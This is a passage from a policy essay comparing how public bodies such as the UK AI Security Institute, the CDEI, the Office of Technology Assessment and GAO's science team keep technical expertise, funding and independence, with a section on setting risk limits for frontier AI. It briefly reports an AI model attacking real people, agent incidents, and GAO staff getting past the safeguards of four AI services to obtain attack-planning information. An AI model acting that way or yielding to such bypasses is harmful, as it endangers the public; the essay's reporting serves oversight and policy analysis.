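The safety institute depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of experts for *Safety first?*, and many evaluators said that current tests suited companies better than the public. *Safety first?* also warns that a developer could let the safety institute test one version of a model and then sell another. Even a small change might override a safety feature, so a good result for the first version could be weak evidence that the second is safe.

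That was in May 2024, when most leading developers had not yet shared an unreleased model with the institute. Despite its dependence on the companies, the institute has since published findings that were awkward for them, including a detailed account of Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacking real people. Outsiders still can't know what it has chosen to leave out.

Besides moving between government and the companies, people can hold roles in both at once. In September 2026 Onwurah complained to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who had accepted what she called a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Clifford meant to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it on AI. In her letter, which the House of Commons published, she called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having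 the person step back from particular decisions.

Legal powers seem to protect a body's independence better than a broad remit does. The CDEI had a broad remit, but it too relied on the cooperation of the organisations it studied. The HFEA gets most of its income from fertility clinics' fees, but it can suspend their licences, so clinics can't punish it by refusing an inspection.

On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, sent a complaint to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee had asked almost two months earlier to meet the institute for the committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee heard nothing definite until that week, when the institute offered a date on which MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne wrote that this was no way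 for a public institution to work with Parliament, and demanded a response by 15 September.

Parliament heard about the institute's work that day from a minister. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs about the summer's incidents with AI agents, including one six weeks earlier in which the institute's own test went wrong.

The institute does not seem to have published a reply to Byrne. Narayan (2026) wrote to him on 23 September welcoming the committee's scrutiny, but was answering a later letter about regulation. In practice, the institute replied by giving evidence on 13 October. The committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) that de Zoete was due to give evidence that day with two senior civil servants, and its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security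 risks* (2026) confirms that the institute appeared.

The delay was discourteous, but it may be partly because the institute had moved departments and was investigating its July incident over the same months. In October, Byrne was angry at the government because officials had admitted that it had not decided how or when to act on AI safety. The committee's November report called the institute's work "invaluable". Burnham announced his principles for AI 12 days after the report, and Byrne wrote that it already contained many of them. Byrne had an interest in claiming the credit as the committee's chair, but the session and the report at least show that MPs can question the institute and use what they learn.

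No act of Parliament requires the AI Security Institute to report to MPs, and this is the more lasting problem. The CDEI was in the same position after 2021, whereas the US National Commission of the 1970s had a legal duty to report to Congress. Parliament could impose a similar duty on the institute without changing what it studies.

### Setting a limit

Ethical expertise might improve the judgement of catastrophic risk, starting with deciding how much risk to allow. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for the chance that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major global security risk, and 1 in 10,000 for the chance that misinformation seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions. No test can show whether the second danger should be allowed to be ten times as likely as the first.

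It also matters whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If the government allowed each new model a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a biological disaster, and companies released 100 such models in a year, the combined chance could reach about 1 in 1,000. A limit for the whole industry would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide how to divide the permitted risk among companies.

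For nuclear power, Starr recommended that the risk to any one person should never exceed that of routine living, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. In a country of 70 million, that would allow up to 7,000 deaths a year. An accident that killed 700,000 people once a century would produce the same average and the same yearly risk to each person, 1 in 10,000. Most people would probably consider the single accident worse, because it could destroy whole cities and the services that survivors need. Risk analysts therefore distinguish the risk to an individual from the risk of an event with many deaths. An ethics panel could help a government decide how much extra weight to give such events, and a survey could show whether the public agreed.

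Testers would then have to make the limit measurable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. For example, Parliament might choose the highest acceptable chance of an engineered pandemic. Biologists and testers would estimate how much laboratory help a model could give before the chance exceeded that limit, and the institute would test new models for that ability. The paper also warns that risk limits may tempt people to produce artificially low estimates, so someone independent must be able to check the companies' figures.

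### Weighing delay against benefit

Suppose a new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. That is 10 deaths on average. Waiting three months for better safeguards would halve the chance and so save five lives, but it would delay a medical use of the model that would have saved 20 people in those months. If the government counts only average deaths, it should not wait.

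An ethicist might object that deaths in a single disaster are worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or that the risk falls on people other than the patients who benefit. A minister advised only by testers could miss both points. A mixed panel might also correct for any bias towards concern among the testers.

But the ethicist's advice is only as good as the estimate. If the true chance could be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, waiting might save, on average, as many as 500 lives or as few as half a life. The government should wait if the risk is at the high end and probably not if it is at the low end, even with the same values. More ethicists on the American biosecurity board would not have supplied the accident data that its contractor lacked.

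## Does specialisation keep expertise, or do money and political support?

The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, while the CDEI never had anyone who could test a frontier model. The institute's narrow remit might explain this difference, but so might its budget of £66 million a year, which is roughly 26 times the CDEI's £2.5 million in 2019, without adjusting for inflation. The institute currently pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000. At that salary, even a CDEI with a narrower remit could have hired only 17 people with its whole budget, leaving nothing for computers.

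The sponsors and dates differed too. The culture department founded the CDEI four years before ChatGPT appeared, and a worried Prime Minister created the institute a year after. With two bodies and at least four differences between them, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The differences also have a common cause, because a Prime Minister who thinks a danger is urgent is likely to give a new body a narrow task, plenty of money and his own attention.

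Comparing a poorly funded specialist with a well-funded generalist would help separate the effects of specialisation, money and political support. The US centre is close to being a poorly funded specialist. It still had skilled testers in July 2026 on about $10 million a year, although it could get help from richer agencies. That May, the number of developers giving it early access to their models had risen to five, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) linked the new agreements to a sharp change in the White House's attitude. The centre therefore gained access when political interest rose, with no known increase in its budget.

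The nearest thing to a rich generalist closed in 1995.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the physical, economic, social and political effects of any technology. Members wanted advice that did not come from the President's officials. One senator had complained in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The OTA's remit was as broad as an ethics body's, but it mostly did technical and economic analysis, and some critics thought it handled ethical questions inconsistently.

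A board with six senators and six representatives controlled the office. Each party had half of these seats, whichever party held the majority in Congress. The board chose the director, who sat on it without a vote, and could dismiss him before his term ended. A study could begin when a committee chair or the board asked for one, or when the director proposed one after consulting the board.

Permanent staff then worked with outside panels and contractors to define the question. Congress capped the staff at 143 for the office's last decade, so contractors supplied much of the specialist knowledge. The finished report set out options and their likely effects without recommending one. Over two decades the office produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents.

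The OTA's annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33.4 million in 2019 prices. That is more than three times what the US centre gets now. The office could require federal departments to give it information, and its board could issue subpoenas. But the law forbade it to run laboratories or test facilities, so it had only three of the four parts of technical competence: skilled people, access to information and a route to decision-makers.

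### The missile-defence study

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The OTA published a sceptical study of the technology by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary.

In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the OTA of putting politics before analysis and revealing sensitive information. Experts from the missile-defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. The OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. Their support is only moderately strong evidence, because the director had picked them and Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

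Later events fit Carter's scepticism. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, although the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to build it. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that the OTA could see that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed, so they said so".

The study made enemies for the office. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". The evenly divided board had not protected the office from accusations of bias. A Heritage paper especially criticised work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, but it also praised the office's independence and quality controls.

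### Why Congress stopped the money

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut congressional staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* connects the OTA's closure to that promise. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, argued that other offices could do its work. He admitted that the OTA had "good, solid professionals" and had done a good job.

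Other critics had a stronger complaint about speed. Studies could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. But *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written when Republican leaders had just announced their plan, points out that people had raised strikingly similar concerns before the OTA existed, so not every criticism was a response to the office's record.

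Some Republicans tried to save the office's work. Representative Henry Hyde backed a proposal to cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs, reduce its budget from $22 million to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee thought the merger would harm that service. The transfer never happened, and Congress paid only for an orderly closure.

Congress has never repealed the 1972 act, so the OTA still exists in law but has no staff or money. In 2019 the House voted to revive it with $6 million, but the final budget left this out. Thirty-four representatives asked for the same amount in the 2026 budget, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. That would have been less than a fifth of the OTA's 1995 budget in real terms.

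The OTA is good evidence that a body with a very broad remit can keep technical experts for more than 20 years. It is weaker evidence that such a body could judge frontier models, because models may improve a lot during a study. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK institute estimates, it would grow about 14-fold over an 18-month study.

### The team at the Government Accountability Office

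The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gradually took over some of the OTA's work. It started with a pilot study of biometric border controls in 2002 and set up a separate science and technology team in 2019. Congress supported the move but, as of 2020, had not given the GAO specific legal authority for technology assessments.

The team had 49 staff in 2019 and 116 in 2021, according to GAO (2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, including 42 people with PhDs in subjects such as microbiology and aerospace engineering. That would have made the team larger than the OTA's permanent staff ever was under its cap.

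GAO's science team may be a little smaller now. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that GAO's total had fallen from 3,556 full-time posts in 2025 to 3,353 in the 2026 budget. If the science team shrank in proportion, it would have about 165 people. GAO's organisation chart still included the team in February 2026 (GAO, 2026).

GAO's science team has studied how companies develop generative AI, how it affects people and the environment, and how doctors and drug companies use AI. GAO's 15-person Innovation Lab wrote a guide to holding federal agencies accountable for their AI systems. GAO can produce a two-page briefing in three months, or answer a technical question from a member of Congress within a day, so it has partly dealt with the old complaint about slow reports.

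For *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, GAO staff reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists and held an expert meeting over several days. They offered 16 policy options but did not test any models. They also reported that no widely accepted criteria existed for assessing what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defence. The UK institute had been measuring models' hacking ability for three years by then, but experts can still disagree about how to measure it.

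GAO has run its own tests, though not necessarily through its science team. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO staff got past the safeguards of four popular AI services and obtained information that could help someone plan a serious attack. The UK institute has also found that safeguards can fail, and GAO, a generalist body, showed this without special access.

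The GAO tested each service with one scenario, and the summary of results includes no comparison with what a person could have found without AI. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how much risk the services add. All four services were already available to the public, so Congress learned about the danger only after release.

### GAO's political position

GAO's audits save money, which gives it a source of support that the OTA lacked. Brown credited its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in 2025, a figure GAO calculated itself. A legislator with no interest in AI may still want to keep the auditors, which also benefits the science team.

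The team also suffers when legislators fall out with its parent agency, GAO. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House has replied that GAO has no authority over it. In May 2026 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by 25%, while a Senate draft in November offered a rise of nearly 6%, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026). GAO has had no permanent head since 2025. A 25% cut spread evenly would reduce the team from 165 people to about 124, for reasons unrelated to its work on AI.

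### Why governments abolish agencies

Political scientists have studied the survival of public agencies in larger samples. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the US agencies of 1923 and 1973, and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. This supported the popular belief that government agencies almost never end. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that the comparison missed every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

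Lewis used the US government's official manual to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of the 426 he found, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the proportion as 62%, though 251 of 426 is 59%. He did not count an agency as ended if it had only changed its name or moved intact into a larger organisation. By that rule, the UK institute has survived its move to the Cabinet Office, while the CDEI's successor ended when the department broke it up.

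He then estimated how different conditions affect an agency's hazard rate, which is its chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. Agencies created by statute had about half the hazard rate of agencies created by executive action. For example, if agencies set up by executive order had a 4% chance of ending each year and statutory agencies had a 2% chance, about 44% of the executive-order agencies and 67% of the statutory ones would still exist after 20 years.

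Politics also made a large difference. The hazard of closure was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was roughly twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. The OTA, which Lewis included, is an exception to both the legal and political patterns, because it had a statute and closed under divided government. Perhaps a president has less reason to defend an office that works for Congress.

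Money had no clear effect in Lewis's results. Agencies with their own line in the federal budget had an estimated hazard of termination 13% lower than others, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect. An agency's starting budget did not clearly predict its survival either. Both are measures of an agency's size and do not show what happens if its budget later falls.

The finding about statutes may partly reflect political support. Congress is more likely to legislate for an agency that many members already want, and such an agency might last longer even without a law. Lewis controlled for several political conditions, but he had no direct measure of each agency's popularity.

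His results also may not fully apply to these cases. He left out advisory commissions and research institutions, so most ethics bodies, and probably the safety institutes, would not have been in his data. British governments usually control the House of Commons, so a statute might protect a UK body less than an American one. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft, includes provisions on the US centre. Even if they became law, the centre would still need money from Congress every year.

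Lewis studied whether agencies survived, not whether they kept their expertise. An agency can lose most of its experts and still exist by law. The American biosecurity board, for example, remains in law although most of its seats are empty.

### The cases side by side

| Body | Breadth | Own technical staff | Money | Legal basis | Access | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEI | All uses of data and AI | No frontier model testers | £2.5m in 2019 | Ministers' decision | By consent | Renamed 2024, broken up 2025 |
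| US National Commission | Research on people | 11 members, five of them researchers | Unknown | Act of Congress | No special access known | Closed after four years |
| France's CCNE | Life sciences and health | Expert members | Unknown | Decree, then law from 1994 | No special access known | Still working |
| HFEA | Fertility and embryo research | Outside scientists advise | About 95% from clinics' fees | Act of Parliament | Can inspect and license | Still working |
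| Recombinant DNA committee | Genetic research | Scientist members, no laboratory | Unknown | Set up within government | Saw risky proposals in advance | Successor closed in 2025 |
| US biosecurity board | Risky biology | Expert members, no laboratory | $147,127 a year | Required by law | Papers and proposals sent to it | Exists, but barely active |
| OTA | All technologies | Up to 143, plus contractors | $21.3m in 1995 | Act of Congress | Could require federal information | Lost its funding in 1995 |
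| GAO science team | All science and technology | 175 projected for 2025 | No separate figure | GAO's decision, with Congress's support | No early access to AI models known | Still working |
| UK institute | Severe AI risks | More than 100 | £66m a year | Ministers' decision | By agreement | Still working, renamed and moved |
| US centre | AI testing and standards | Unknown number | $10m a year | Executive decision | Agreements with five developers | Still working, renamed twice |
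| EU AI Office | General-purpose models and the wider AI market | Some of its 125-plus staff | Unknown | Powers under the AI Act | Can demand it | Still working |

Specialisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping expertise. The OTA and the GAO team have had large technical staffs despite very broad remits, while the recombinant DNA committee was a specialist body and its successor still closed. But the only two national bodies known to have tested frontier models before release are specialists. This may be because a narrow task makes it easier to build secure facilities and win developers' trust, or just because governments gave the job to new specialist bodies.

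Money matters more clearly for building expertise than for keeping an institution alive. The UK institute could not pay its more than 100 technical staff on the CDEI's old budget. The US centre does useful work with much less money, but relies partly on other agencies. The OTA's funding peaked in cash terms in the year Congress decided to close it.

Political support fits more of the cases than breadth, money or a statute does, but it is the hardest to measure. Saying that an agency closed because it had lost support proves nothing if the closure is the only sign of the loss. The OTA's loss of support was visible earlier, in Helms's attacks and the Republicans' announced plan. The CDEI's was visible when the promise of a statute was dropped, two years before ministers closed its board. Other closures are harder to interpret. For example, the US health department ended the recombinant DNA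 committee's successor along with many other committees.

Bodies also seem more likely to last when other people rely on their work. Clinics need licences from the HFEA, and Congress wants GAO's audits. France's CCNE is a partial counterexample. It has lasted more than 40 years by giving advice, although regular revisions of the bioethics laws create demand for that advice.

Eleven bodies are too few to separate these explanations. Even if breadth, money, legal basis, access and political support were each rated only high or low, there would be 32 combinations, most without an example. The eleven are also well-known cases rather than a random sample, and several of those that still exist are less than four years old. No generalist adviser with the OTA's breadth is known to have had early access to frontier models, so there is no evidence of how well one would use it.
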